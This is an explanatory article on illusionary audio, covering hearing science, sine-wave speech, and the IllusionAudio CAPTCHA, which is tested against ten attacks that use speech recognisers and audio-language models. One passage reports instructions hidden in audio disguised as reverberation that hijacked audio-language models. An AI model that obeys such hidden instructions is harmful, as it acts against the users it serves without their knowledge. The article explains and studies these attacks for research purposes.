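# Illusionary audio generation: sounds that people and machines hear differently

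## How a sound's signal and what is heard can differ

Illusionary audio is sound designed so that what people hear differs from what its signal contains or from a machine's output. The machine is usually a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or an audio-language model, a large language model that also takes in sound and can answer questions about it. The name comes from one component of IllusionAudio, a 2026 listening test for telling people from bots. Psychologists made many of these sounds to study hearing, decades before anyone had a use for them in computer security.

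The ear and software discard different parts of a sound's signal, so people and machines can hear the same sound differently. Many listeners can follow speech reduced to a few whistles, for example, but a speech recogniser may not. Music can also contain an instruction hidden so well that only software detects it.

### Waveform, spectrogram and formant

Sound is a pressure wave in air. A microphone measures the pressure at one point thousands of times a second, and these measurements form the waveform. The simplest waveform is a pure tone, in which the pressure rises and falls in a sine curve a fixed number of times per second. That number is the tone's frequency, in hertz (Hz). Every other sound can be described as a sum of pure tones, and a standard calculation called the Fourier transform finds their frequencies and strengths.

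A spectrogram is a picture of how a sound's energy spreads over frequency from moment to moment. Software applies the Fourier transform to successive short slices of the sound and lays the results side by side, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A steady whistle appears as a single horizontal line, while a hiss fills the whole height of the picture evenly.

Two processes shape the sound of speech. The vocal cords open and close at regular intervals, perhaps 100 or 200 times a second, producing energy at that rate (the fundamental frequency) and at whole multiples of it (the harmonics). The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The strengthened bands are called formants, and they move whenever the tongue, jaw or lips move. The first two formants help to define the vowel, according to McDermott's handbook chapter *Audition*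 (2018). In a man's "ee" they lie at roughly 300 and 2,300 Hz, and in "ah" at roughly 700 and 1,100 Hz. Singing "ah" on a higher note spreads the harmonics further apart, but the formants stay about where they were, so the vowel is still "ah". A designer can therefore make sine-wave speech by keeping the movement of the formants and discarding nearly everything else about a voice.

### What the ear passes on

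Pressure changes in the ear canal push the eardrum, and three small bones pass the movement on to the cochlea, a coiled tube of fluid in the inner ear. A membrane along the tube varies in thickness and stiffness from one end to the other, so each place on it vibrates most strongly at its own frequency. Hair cells at each place turn the vibration into nerve signals. Noba's *Hearing*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, compares the cochlea to a prism that spreads light into colours. McDermott describes it in engineering terms as a bank of filters, each of which passes one range of frequencies and stops the rest.

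How wide the filters are matters a good deal for what follows. For young listeners with normal hearing, *Treatment Tone Spacing and Acute Effects of Acoustic Coordinated Reset Stimulation* gives this formula, which researchers derived from experiments with noise:

ERB = 24.7 × (0.00437 × f + 1)

Here f is the filter's centre frequency in Hz, and ERB, the equivalent rectangular bandwidth, is its width in Hz. The filter is about 57 Hz wide at 300 Hz and about 456 Hz wide at 4,000 Hz, so the ear separates neighbouring low tones well but merges high ones with the same spacing.

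Some of what a waveform contains never changes the activity of the nerve, because it doesn't move the membrane enough. Engineers express sound pressure in decibels (dB), as 20 × log10(p / 20 micropascals), where p is the pressure. Zero decibels is about the quietest sound a person can perceive, and 120 dB is dangerously loud. By Noba's figures, a sound at 120 dB is a trillion times as intense as one at 0 dB.

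The threshold also depends on frequency. Young people with normal hearing perceive sounds from about 20 Hz to 20,000 Hz. They hear best between around 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a region that the ear canal amplifies. Sensitivity drops steeply near the bottom of the range, so a tone can have plenty of energy in the file while a listener at ordinary volume hears nothing. Loudness depends on how the file is played, so a sound that is inaudible on one person's laptop may be faintly audible on another's headphones.

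Listeners can also miss very short silences. A filter keeps ringing briefly after its input stops, and a narrow filter rings longer than a wide one, so the ringing can bridge the gap. In *80 Hz auditory steady state responses (ASSR) elicited by silent gaps*, listeners needed a gap of 2.76 milliseconds on average to notice it in broadband noise, a hiss with energy across a wide range of frequencies. The same paper cites an estimate of 6 to 8 milliseconds for pure tones between 400 and 1,000 Hz. *Verification of a Mobile Psychoacoustic Test System*, which used a narrower band of noise, gives an expected range of 3 to 6 milliseconds for adults with normal hearing. These thresholds differ, but most people will miss a gap shorter than about 2 milliseconds.

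These thresholds are for one sound in a quiet room. A second sound raises them, which is called masking. For example, someone in the shower may not hear the phone ring. According to Noba, masking mainly requires the two sounds to overlap in frequency, so that the louder one swamps the response to the quieter one in the same part of the cochlea. Low sounds mask high ones more readily than the reverse, particularly when the low ones are loud. A piece of music therefore has a masking threshold, the level at each frequency and moment below which listeners can't hear an added sound. Engineers can calculate this threshold and then add another sound below it.

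### Grouping and filling in

The ear almost always receives a mixture of sounds, and the brain has to work out what produced it. McDermott calls this an ill-posed problem because many different sets of sounds would add up to the same waveform, and only assumptions about natural sounds can narrow them down. Frequencies that are all multiples of one fundamental rarely occur together by accident, so listeners hear them as a single sound. If one of them is mistuned, listeners hear it separately from the rest. Components that start together also fuse. When a high tone and a low tone alternate quickly and are far enough apart in frequency, listeners hear two streams and become worse at judging the order of tones across them.

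The same sort of assumption lets people hear sounds that aren't there. In 1970 the psychologist Richard Warren took a recorded sentence and replaced the first "s" of "legislatures", along with the bits of sound next to it, with a cough. According to *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners*, his listeners said that all the speech sounds were present, and they could not tell exactly where the cough had occurred. Researchers call this effect phonemic restoration, after phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words.

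*Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* describes how people can hear a missing phoneme when noise replaces it, but hear a gap when silence does. A cough or a burst of noise could have covered an "s", whereas silence could not. Similarly, McDermott reports that a tone interrupted by noise bursts seems to continue through them only if the bursts are strong enough, in the right part of the spectrum, to have masked it. The brain reasonably infers that another sound has hidden the missing part, and people who build illusions create sounds for which that inference is wrong.

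The sound people restore depends on what they expect. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* gives the example of noise followed by "ask", which can be heard as "mask" or "task". The deciding evidence can even come after the noise. Warren and Sherman played "deli", then noise, then either "ery" or "eration", and the ending alone could determine whether listeners heard a "v" (as in "delivery") or a "b" (as in "deliberation") in the noise.

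Recordings taken directly from the human cortex suggest that listeners fill in a missing speech sound as they hear the word, rather than guessing the word afterwards when the experimenter asks. In *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex*, activity in the auditory areas represented the missing sound in real time. Before that, activity in a language area in the left frontal cortex already predicted which word the person would later report.

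### A pitch of 100 Hz with nothing at 100 Hz

Play three pure tones together, at 200, 300 and 400 Hz. The waveform is

x(t) = sin(2π × 200t) + sin(2π × 300t) + sin(2π × 400t)

with t in seconds. Its spectrogram shows three lines and nothing below 200 Hz. Even so, many people hear a single low note with a pitch of 100 Hz. This is the missing fundamental.

In 10 milliseconds, the 200, 300 and 400 Hz tones complete exactly two, three and four cycles, so their combined waveform begins again. No shorter interval contains a whole number of cycles of all three tones. After 5 milliseconds, for example, the 300 Hz tone is halfway through a cycle. The waveform therefore repeats 100 times a second, just as it would if a 100 Hz tone were also present.

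The brain could work out this pitch in two ways. The tones are 100 Hz apart and the cochlea's filters around 300 Hz are only about 57 Hz wide, so each tone produces a separate response along the cochlea, and the brain could compare these responses with a template of two, three and four times 100 Hz. It could also use timing, since at low frequencies nerve fibres tend to fire at the peaks of the vibration, so their firing pattern repeats at the same rate as the waveform. McDermott describes both explanations but considers neither conclusive.

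An older theory wrongly held that distortion in the ear physically produces the missing tone. The ear's mechanics do distort sound slightly, and two tones at f1 and f2 can create extra ones at f2 − f1 and 2 × f1 − f2, both of which equal 100 Hz when the tones are at 200 and 300 Hz. But in 1954 J. C. R. Licklider added noise that would have masked any such extra tone, and listeners still heard the pitch. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that the pitch also survives when researchers cancel the difference tone acoustically.

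The effect is less universal than textbooks suggest. Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Being Wrong Is Right*, explain it with these same three tones and also asked 20 people whether a sound without its fundamental had the same pitch as one with it. Only 55% said yes, which is close to what guessing would give. Part of the reason may be that removing the fundamental also changes the sound's timbre, which some people could have taken for a change of pitch. But some listeners do tend to report the missing fundamental and others the higher tones that are physically there, as *Individual Differences in the Frequency-Following Response* describes. *Harmonic vowels and neural dynamics* calls these preferences remarkably stable, and adds that the number and order of the harmonics can strengthen or weaken the effect.

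The physical ground truth is the answer that comes from measuring the signal, and the human-reference answer is the one most people give. Whether a sound counts as an illusion depends partly on which property of the signal is measured. In this example, if the question is whether the sound contains a tone at 100 Hz, the physical ground truth is no, but a listener who hears the low note will probably say yes. If the question is how often the waveform repeats, measurement gives 100 times a second, which agrees with the listener. Hearing researchers define pitch as what people perceive of a waveform's repetition, so by that standard nobody has made a mistake.

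### How machines take in sound

A typical speech recogniser first converts the waveform into a spectrogram. It cuts the waveform into overlapping frames, often 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures each frame's energy in several dozen frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly imitates the ear. A neural network called the encoder converts the frames into lists of numbers that summarise each moment, taking the surrounding sound into account. A second network, the decoder, then produces text piece by piece. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next piece from the encoder's output and the text so far.

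A front end that divides audio into 25-millisecond frames also loses information, so the recogniser that uses it does not receive everything in the file. A silence of 3 milliseconds fills about an eighth of a frame and hardly changes its energy. The gap is easy to find in the waveform, but the recogniser may have little trace of it.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs for audio-language models. Early systems ran a recogniser first and passed only the text to a language model, losing tone of voice and background sounds. Newer ones feed the sound in directly. In the discrete-token design, software extracts acoustic features and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The language model then processes the entry numbers, called audio tokens, much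 as it processes pieces of words. The continuous-feature design has no codebook and instead uses a small network, called an adapter, to translate the features into the numerical space the model uses for text. Some models combine tokens, which are compact, with continuous features, which preserve more acoustic detail.

Developers train a recogniser on recordings paired with transcripts, adjusting the network until the correct transcript becomes probable. The procedure does little to constrain how the network will respond to a sound unlike any in the recordings. If every vowel in the training data had formants, harmonics and a little breath noise, the network could have learned to depend on any mixture of these, because every mixture worked. The recogniser may or may not still identify a vowel without harmonics, and usually the only way to find out is to test it.

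A decoder that has only ever produced words can transcribe a noise as a sentence if the noise shares the right features with speech. An attacker with access to the network can cause such errors deliberately by calculating which small changes to a recording would make a chosen text more probable. Security researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations.

The differences between what people and machines hear are not permanent, because once developers know about a kind of sound, they can generate thousands of examples and train models on them. In 2018 McDermott wrote that smartphones recognised speech reasonably well in quiet but were "all but useless" in a noisy restaurant, a claim few people would make now.

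### Three relations, and who makes use of them

People can recover a message that machines miss, and they need surprisingly little of the original signal to do so. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers split speech into a few frequency bands, keep only the rise and fall of energy in each, and replace the rest with noise. *Neural adaptations to temporal cues degradation in early blind* cites a study in which listeners still identified 90% of the words. Sine-wave speech is another example. Whether machines miss the message depends on their training data, so this is the relation between signal and hearing most likely to go out of date.

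People can also hear sounds that are not in the signal, such as Warren's "s" or the note at 100 Hz. A machine that measures the signal accurately will then give a different result from what people report. *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, 2026) found that most of the tested models' answers matched the physical signal on a group of acoustic illusions that included the missing fundamental. Better measurement will not remove this difference, but a developer could train a model to predict what people report.

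Machines can detect sounds that people do not hear because they are below the threshold of hearing or masked by another sound. In the pilot test by Bao and colleagues, 19 of the 20 listeners counted no sound when the researchers played a strongly attenuated one, and 18 counted none when they played a very low tone. A program could measure both sounds in the file, but listeners may start to hear them if they turn up the volume.

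Borderline cases can fit more than one of these relations. When a listener misses a 2-millisecond gap, the mismatch can be described either as a silence in the signal that the person did not hear or as a continuous sound that the person heard but the signal does not contain.

Websites can use sounds that people and software answer differently to tell the two apart. A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is an automatic test that is meant to let people through and stop bots. Sites put one in front of account registration or comment forms to limit spam and the mass copying of content. Most CAPTCHAs use images, which shuts out blind people and many others with poor sight, so services such as Google's reCAPTCHA and Amazon's AWS WAF offer an audio version. The user listens and types an answer, which a program called the verifier accepts or rejects.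 The human pass rate is the share of challenges on which a person is accepted, and the machine pass rate is the same share for an automated solver. A useful test needs a high human pass rate and a low machine pass rate. Achieving only one of these is easy, since a recording of pure static would stop every bot but also every person.

Audio CAPTCHAs have traditionally relied on messages that people can recover but machines miss. Early ones asked users to type spoken digits or words heard through added noise, and attackers broke many of them as speech recognition improved. Bao and colleagues reverse this by having the verifier accept the reference answer from human listeners even when it is physically wrong, so that a solver that measures the sound accurately fails.

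Attackers mostly want sounds that machines register but people do not. A voice assistant may follow an instruction hidden in a recording while its owner hears nothing odd. Chen and colleagues disguised such instructions as natural reverberation and hijacked all 13 audio-language models they tried, with average success rates between 79% and 96% depending on the kind of misbehaviour they wanted to cause.

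## Sine-wave speech and who can understand it

Sine-wave speech replaces a voice with a few pure tones that follow its formants. In September 1977 Alvin Liberman, then president of Haskins Laboratories, a speech research institute in New Haven, wanted speech-like sounds that nobody could identify as words. His colleague Philip Rubin fed formant frequencies measured from a recorded sentence, "Where were you a year ago?", into a music program he had been writing. In *SWS*, Rubin (2005) recalls hoping to make out the beat of the syllables at best, but he clearly heard the sentence over a background of whistles and pops. Liberman couldn't use the sounds, because people who had once heard the words found it hard to stop hearing them. Psychologists still use sine-wave speech in experiments.

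### How to make it

Software first analyses a recording in short steps, every 10 milliseconds in the usual Haskins procedure, and estimates the frequency and level of the lowest three or four formants. Somebody then has to correct the errors. If the software misses the second formant for a moment, it counts the third as the second, and the tone would leap up and back again. A person or a program fills such gaps by interpolation and fades each tone in and out to avoid clicks. Finally, the software generates one pure tone per formant and adds them up:

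s(t) = A1(t) × sin φ1(t) + A2(t) × sin φ2(t) + A3(t) × sin φ3(t)

Here A1(t) is the level of the first formant at time t, and φ1(t) is the phase of its tone, which advances at 2π × f1(t) radians per second, where f1(t) is the formant's frequency in Hz. The other two tones work the same way. The phase has to accumulate over time because putting a changing frequency directly into sin(2π × f × t) produces the wrong pitch. In *An Introduction to Sine-Wave Speech*, Davis points readers to ready-made scripts, so making a replica no longer requires a laboratory.

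Sine-wave speech keeps very little of the original recording. Its three tones each have a frequency and a level, updated 100 times a second, which makes 600 numbers a second, compared with typically 16,000 in a recording made for a speech recogniser. The harmonics are gone, along with the pitch of the speaker's voice and the buzz of the vocal cords. Each formant shrinks from a broad band to a thin line. The hiss of an "s" and the burst of a "t" also disappear, although a designer can make a tone roughly follow the path of the hiss.

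The replica keeps the movement of the resonances. When a man glides from "ee" to "ah", his first formant rises and his second falls, and the first two tones do the same. No tone sounds like speech on its own. Rubin's listeners described single tones as whistles, or as bird calls for the third formant. Trained listeners can often identify a sentence from two tones, but less reliably than from three.

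The missing harmonics make sine-wave speech sound less natural and harder to understand. Toth and Kocsor (2003), in *Harmonic alternatives to sine-wave speech*, also kept only three tones at each moment, but picked them from components present in the original recording. Listeners judged the result more natural and more intelligible than ordinary sine-wave speech.

### Listeners who know it is speech and listeners who don't

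Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1981) ran the first controlled experiment, reported in *Speech perception without traditional speech cues*. They played people the same three-tone replica of "Where were you a year ago?" but varied the instructions. Listeners who were asked only what they heard gave answers such as "bad electronic music" and "radio interference", according to *Sinewave Synthesis* by Rubin, Remez and Pardo. When the experimenters instead asked listeners to transcribe a strangely synthesised sentence, without revealing any of its words, they readily did so.

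At the time, many theories held that listeners identify speech sounds by short acoustic details, such as the pop of a "p" or the hum of an "m". The replica has none of these. Rubin, Remez and Pardo ask which acoustic elements are essential for perceiving speech, and answer "None". In their view, listeners perceive speech from the pattern of change, whatever sound carries it.

A single sentence is weak evidence of how well people do in general, and this one suits the method unusually well. Nearly all of it is vowels and vowel-like consonants, with no "s" or "t", which the tones would lose. Saldaña, Pisoni and colleagues (1996) found that a later set of sine-wave sentences was much harder to understand than the 1981 result suggested. But Barker and Cooke (1999), in *Is the sine-wave speech cocktail party worth attending?*, describe untrained listeners as highly reliable. Rubin's history cites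 an intermediate result, in which 25 adults with normal hearing got 65% of the syllables right from the sound alone. They got 86% when they could also see the speaker's face, and 18% from the silent face alone.

Rubin notes that non-native speakers of English usually do very poorly with English sine-wave sentences. Presumably native listeners use what they know about likely words and sounds to fill in what the tones leave out.

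### Why people hear whistles first

A naive listener who reports several simultaneous whistles describes the physical sound correctly, because three oscillators produced it.

The ear's usual grouping rules, which also fuse tones that change together, lead to the same answer. Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Perceptual Organization of Speech*, point out that formants mostly don't move in step. The first can stay nearly level while the second changes sharply. In a real voice, the pulsing of the vocal cords still links the formants by giving them all the same rhythm and making every component a multiple of one fundamental. Sine-wave speech removes both links.

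Putting one of them back, by making all the tones pulse in loudness together, helped listeners understand the sentences in an experiment cited in *Modeling the recognition of sine-wave sentences* (Barker and Cooke, 1996). Barker and Cooke then trained a speech recogniser on sine-wave speech, and it got 85% of the words right with or without the pulsing. So the pulsing probably adds no information about the words and only makes it easier for people to treat the tones as one source.

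It is harder to explain why anyone hears speech in the tones at all. Remez and colleagues argue that the grouping rules can't account for even ordinary speech. By their count, listeners who grouped sounds by similarity would split "The steady drip is worse than a drenching rain" into ten separate streams of hums, hisses and clicks, but everyone hears one person talking. The researchers conclude that people are separately sensitive to the way a vocal tract changes sound, and that this sensitivity works on tones too.

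Albert Bregman, whose theory of grouping they were attacking, thought that stored knowledge played a larger part. In *Sine-wave-analog speech*, Bregman (1992) compares the replica to a cartoon of a face. He explains the sudden "snap" from noise to speech by learned patterns, which either the sound or the experimenter's suggestion can activate. The effect of the 1981 instructions fits this explanation better. But listeners had never heard speech made of whistles, so the stored patterns must have been abstract enough to match it, which means the two positions are not very different.

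People also differ in how easily they start to hear the speech. Kafadar, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis*, used a related signal whose tones stay at fixed frequencies across the spectrum and change only in level. They asked 17 healthy people and 19 people at high risk of psychosis to report on each trial whether they detected speech. Before any training, the typical healthy participant never did, even though the question gave them reason to think speech might be there. The at-risk group detected it more often, with a median of only about 4%, but one person reached 80%. The researchers interpreted this as a stronger prior expectation of speech, which would also make hallucinated voices more likely. The samples are small, so the true difference between the groups could easily be smaller or larger than it looks.

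### What a hint does

Telling people the words is a much stronger hint than telling them only that a sound is speech. On Davis's demonstration page, visitors play a sine-wave sentence, then the clear recording, then the sine-wave sentence again, which now sounds like an intelligible voice. Researchers call this change pop-out, and the hint that causes it is a form of priming.

But the clear recording reveals both the words and how they sounded. Corcoran, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses*, separated the two by giving the hint in writing. They recruited 21 adults and excluded two from the analysis because their recordings of brain activity were faulty. On each trial, a participant heard a degraded sentence three times in a row and rated its clarity from 1 ("I did not understand anything") to 4 ("I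 clearly understood everything"). A screen then showed the same sentence, a different one or a row of hash symbols for four seconds, after which the participant heard the identical sound again and gave a second rating. Half of the trials used sine-wave speech and half used noise-vocoded speech, which is rebuilt from a few bands of noise.

The matching text reliably made both kinds of speech clearer, but the wrong text and the hash symbols did not. The wrong sentences resembled the right ones in grammar and length, so just having a plausible sentence in mind was not enough to make the speech clearer.

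Because the participants had just read the words, they might have confused knowing them with hearing them, and their ratings can't separate the two. Brain recordings partly address this problem. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, while each participant listened to nearly 12 minutes of an ordinary audiobook. They used these recordings to build a decoder that estimates the rise and fall of a sound's loudness from the brain activity it causes. For the degraded sentences, the decoder's estimates were closer to the real sound after participants read matching text. So the text changed how well the brain followed the sound, as well as what people reported hearing.

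Zoefel, Gilbert and Davis (2023) studied the same question in *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech*, using a task that listeners could not do just by knowing the words. The sentences had five evenly spaced words, such as "pick eight blue cow up", but in half of the trials one of the middle words came slightly early or late. Listeners trained to hear the sine-wave version as speech detected the irregular rhythm better than untrained listeners who heard the same sounds as non-speech. This is more convincing than a clarity rating because the listeners' answers could be wrong.

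Meng, Li Hegner and colleagues (2026), in *Prior exposure to speech rapidly modulates cortical processing of high-level linguistic structure*, studied where in the brain the hint takes effect, using noise-vocoded rather than sine-wave speech. They recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 23 people. When people heard a clear version first, their brain activity tracked the phrases and sentences of the degraded version more closely, mainly in the left hemisphere. Tracking at the rate of single words, which the sound itself already marks, did not change significantly. A separate group also typed more words correctly after hearing a matching clear sentence, but this is weaker evidence because they could have typed the clear sentence from memory.

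Davis reports that after several examples, listeners start to understand new sine-wave sentences the first time they hear them, without a hint.

### Recognisers trained on ordinary speech

In 1996, Barker and Cooke ran what is still the most informative machine test, comparing recognisers trained on natural speech with one trained on sine-wave speech.

| Training material | Test material | Words recognised |
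|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | Natural speech | 92% |
| Sine-wave speech | Sine-wave speech | 85% |
| Natural speech | Sine-wave speech | 5% |
| Natural speech, with a changed recognition method | Sine-wave speech | 46% |

The second row shows that three tones carry nearly all the information a recogniser needs. The third shows that training on natural speech barely helped it extract that information.

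The last row is the most interesting because nobody had retrained the recogniser. Sine-wave speech has energy in three narrow frequency bands and almost none between them. A recogniser that compares the whole spectrum with natural speech will count those gaps as evidence against every word. Barker and Cooke used a technique developed for partly hidden speech, which matches the parts that are available and treats the rest as missing. *Modelling the recognition of spectrally reduced speech* (Barker and Cooke, 1997), a follow-up, specifies that this works when the recogniser represents sounds by their spectral peaks. The change produced about half the improvement that training on sine-wave speech would have. It also bears on the dispute about people, since it suggests that knowledge of ordinary speech can be enough if the listener applies it differently.

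These recognisers are old by the standards of the field. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (Alavilli, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper's small "base" version on 795 sine-wave recordings made with four tones. It compared this with a new model that combined Whisper's internal representation of the speech with another network's representation of the speaker's voice, and learned to identify both the words and the speaker. The joint model made fewer errors on sine-wave speech than Whisper.

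"Fewer errors" needs some care here. They scored the models by character error rate:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of characters in the correct text

A blank transcript scores 1, because every character counts as a deletion. A model that invents text can score above 1, which is worse than transcribing nothing. On speech vocoded with only one or four bands of noise, Whisper's error rate reached almost 2, while the joint model's stayed below 1. The joint model may have recognised more of the speech or just invented less text. Its designers suggest that predicting whole words hurts Whisper in noise. They also trained a version that predicts characters without any information about the speaker, and in heavy noise it did better than the original Whisper but worse than the joint model. Information about the speaker therefore seems to help somewhat, which is a little surprising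 for sounds that contain no recognisable voice.

Machines recognise noise-vocoded speech much better when it has more bands. In *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations*, Sinha and Azadpour (2023) used a version of Whisper with over 1.5 billion parameters, about 20 times the size of the base model. It recognised around 25% of sentences with four bands, over 90% with six and 99% at best. Single words were harder, at 10% with four bands and 60% with six. The pattern closely followed published results from people, who did slightly better in the hardest conditions. Sinha and Azadpour point out that people in such experiments expect distorted speech and get used to it, whereas Whisper carries nothing over from one recording to the next.

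Whisper's input, a spectrogram, is a likely reason for the gap between vocoded and sine-wave speech. Vocoded speech fills the spectrogram's frequency bands with roughly the right amounts of energy at the right times, whereas sine-wave speech leaves most of them empty and so resembles the training data much less. Nobody has shown that this is the whole explanation, and the two Whisper studies are hard to compare directly because they used models of different sizes.

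### Missing data or a deeper difference

Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, think that at least some machine failures have a more fundamental cause than a lack of training data. They tested several kinds of speech-recognition network on a series of distortions that psychologists had already tried on people. Their comparison is the best guide to what such failures mean, although it did not include sine-wave speech.

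Without any special training, the networks behaved much like people on many kinds of distorted speech. For example, people understand speech nearly perfectly when it is cut into pieces of up to 50 milliseconds and each piece is played backwards. They do steadily worse with longer pieces, and the networks' scores followed much the same curve. The networks also resembled people on speech that was stretched, compressed or blurred into coarse blocks of time and frequency. When noise or silence replaced parts of the signal, only some of the networks showed the human pattern.

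The networks' clear failure was with "repackaged" speech. People struggle to understand speech played at two or three times its normal rate. They understand it much better when the fast speech is cut into short pieces separated by silences, so that the whole takes as long as the original, even though the silences contain no information. Every network got steadily worse as the silences grew. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that human hearing has its own rhythm, perhaps from regular cycles in the brain, and that the silences bring the speech back into step with it. The networks have no such rhythm, and the researchers conclude that different training or larger models would not solve the problem and that the architecture would have to change.

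The failure is well supported, since it appeared in every architecture and across the whole range of settings. The conclusion about training is less certain, because the study did not include a network trained on repackaged speech. The paper later acknowledges that training on distorted speech might close some of the gaps for engineering purposes. A network trained on thousands of hours of repackaged speech would most likely learn to transcribe it, but that would not explain why people can understand it without practice.

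Barker and Cooke showed that a machine can learn to transcribe sine-wave speech, with a score of 85%. The evidence is much less favourable on whether a machine trained only on ordinary speech can work it out as people do, knowing only that it is speech, though most of that evidence is old.

Some recent results suggest that people and machines still process speech differently. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) reports that changes in speaking rate affect Whisper's errors and people's understanding in different ways. It suggests that the cause may be how the network learned to spread its attention over time, and warns engineers against using Whisper as a stand-in for human listeners. This counts against the optimistic reading of the vocoding results, that Whisper is a very good stand-in.

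Audio-language models offer a closer parallel to priming, because a user can give them a written hint along with the sound. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested ten models, including versions of Qwen3-Omni and Gemma 4, on dysarthric speech, which is slurred because the speaker has poor control of the speech muscles. It tried a range of prompts and found that the models can fail to use the context. This is only suggestive, because slurred speech is a different problem from sine-wave speech. A proper test would follow Corcoran and colleagues by giving the model a sine-wave sentence with the right text, the wrong text or no text. The wrong text is essential, because otherwise a model that simply repeats its hint would get a perfect score.

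Someone building a bot only needs the answer to the first question. Software can turn any transcribed recording into sine-wave speech and keep the transcript, so matched training data is easy to make and practically unlimited. This is a problem for systems meant to keep machines out with these sounds, such as the IllusionAudio CAPTCHA.

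## IllusionAudio, a CAPTCHA built on sine-wave speech

A website could use sine-wave speech to stop bots if people understood it and software did not. In January 2026, Ding, Wan and colleagues presented such a test, IllusionAudio, in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*. None of the machines they tried passed it, and the people in their user study solved every challenge at the first attempt. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the people were probably matching sounds rather than understanding speech unaided, and a program can match sounds too.

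### How IllusionAudio makes a challenge

IllusionAudio has three modules. The first produces short spoken clips without human annotators. Kokoro, a text-to-speech model, generates a phrase several times with different random seeds so that the clips vary. The software discards any clip longer than 2 seconds and scores the rest for intelligibility, taking loudness and tone quality into account. A speech recogniser also transcribes the clips, and the software uses any differences from the intended text to adjust the prompt for the next round. The software keeps the clips that score above a threshold and stops when it has enough.

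This quality control has the side effect of favouring clean clips that a recogniser transcribes well. Every challenge includes one of these clips, so a bot can usually find out which words to look for.

The second module, "illusionary audio generation", turns the clean clips into sine-wave speech:

x̃ = S(x; ψ)

Here x is the clean clip, S is the program that generates the tones, and ψ stands for its settings, which are the length of the analysis window, the step from one window to the next and the number of formants. Ding and colleagues worried that an attacker might reverse this step and recover ordinary speech. They therefore added an "irreversible conversion", which downsamples the result:

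x̂ = M(x̃; φ), with φ drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.8

Downsampling reduces the number of measurements, or samples, per second. A factor of 0.5 reduces 16,000 samples a second to 8,000. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the downsampled clip permanently loses everything above 4,000 Hz. But the tones that follow the first three formants mostly lie below 4,000 Hz, so the part of the signal that identifies the words remains available to both listeners and attackers.

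In the third module, the user hears a clean reference clip, listens to a small set of other clips and picks the sine-wave clip with the same words. Users have to play every option before answering, and they can replay all or part of any clip. A short training session introduces sine waves. Ding and colleagues had users choose between clips because this format suits people who find typing difficult. Arkose Labs, a company that sells CAPTCHAs, also uses it.

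Multiple choice makes some attacks easier because a bot can guess, use a simple cue such as loudness, or learn a fixed pattern in the options. The software therefore varies the wording of the task and the mix of options. It also sometimes includes the unmodified clip to mislead programs that compare loudness.

### Ten attacks on seven older designs

To find out whether websites needed a new CAPTCHA design, Ding and colleagues built ACEval, a framework for attacking audio CAPTCHAs with off-the-shelf models. In one kind of attack, an audio-language model receives the recording directly, and software extracts the answer from its reply. For this attack, they used Qwen-Audio-Chat, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and SeaLLMs-Audio-7B. They tested each model once with a plain request and once with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks it to reason step by step.

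The other kind of attack has two stages. First, an OpenAI speech recogniser, either GPT-4o-Transcript or its smaller "mini" version, transcribes the recording. Then the language model GPT-4o works out the answer from the text. Each recogniser ran with and without a hint about the task, which brings the total to ten attacks.

Ding and colleagues collected 30 challenges from each of seven designs and tested them against the ten attacks and on people. They describe all seven as widely deployed, although Math and Character come from research by Valerie Fanelle and colleagues on CAPTCHAs for blind people.

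| Design | What the user does | Machine pass rate across ten attacks | Challenges solved at first attempt by all listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Types spoken numbers, with no noise | 93–100% | 100% |
| Google | Types distorted speech heard in noise | 70–97% | 23% |
| Character | Counts how often a digit occurs | 17–97% | 50% |
| Math | Solves a spoken sum | 0–63% | 80% |
| MTCaptcha | Types numbers spoken over music | 10–47% | 80% |
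| Arkose Labs | Identifies and classifies sounds | 3–47% | 77% |
| Telephone | Types speech from a simulated noisy phone line | 3–30% | 23% |
| IllusionAudio | Matches a sine-wave clip to a clean one | 0% | 100% |

The last column is stricter than an ordinary human pass rate. Three people tried each challenge, and Ding and colleagues recorded the highest number of attempts any of them needed, so a challenge counts as solved at the first attempt only if all three people solved it then. If each person passes independently, the 50% for Character corresponds to a human pass rate of about 79%, and the 80% for Math to about 93%. Bao and colleagues later reproduced the same two designs, tested them on 50 people and measured 84% and 90%, so this interpretation is probably right. By the same calculation, the 23% for Google's audio CAPTCHA means that perhaps six people in ten pass at the first attempt.

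Geetest, Google and Character each had at least one attack that passed more than 90% of the time. The best attack on each of the other four designs passed between 30% and 63% of the time. Across all seven designs, the audio-language models passed 42% of the time on average and the recognisers 50%.

A bot doesn't need a high pass rate, because it can usually request another challenge. With a 30% pass rate, it needs between three and four attempts on average. A site can limit repeated failures from one address, but attackers who register accounts in bulk often have many addresses. So none of the seven older designs was safe. Telephone resisted machines best, but it was also one of the two hardest for people.

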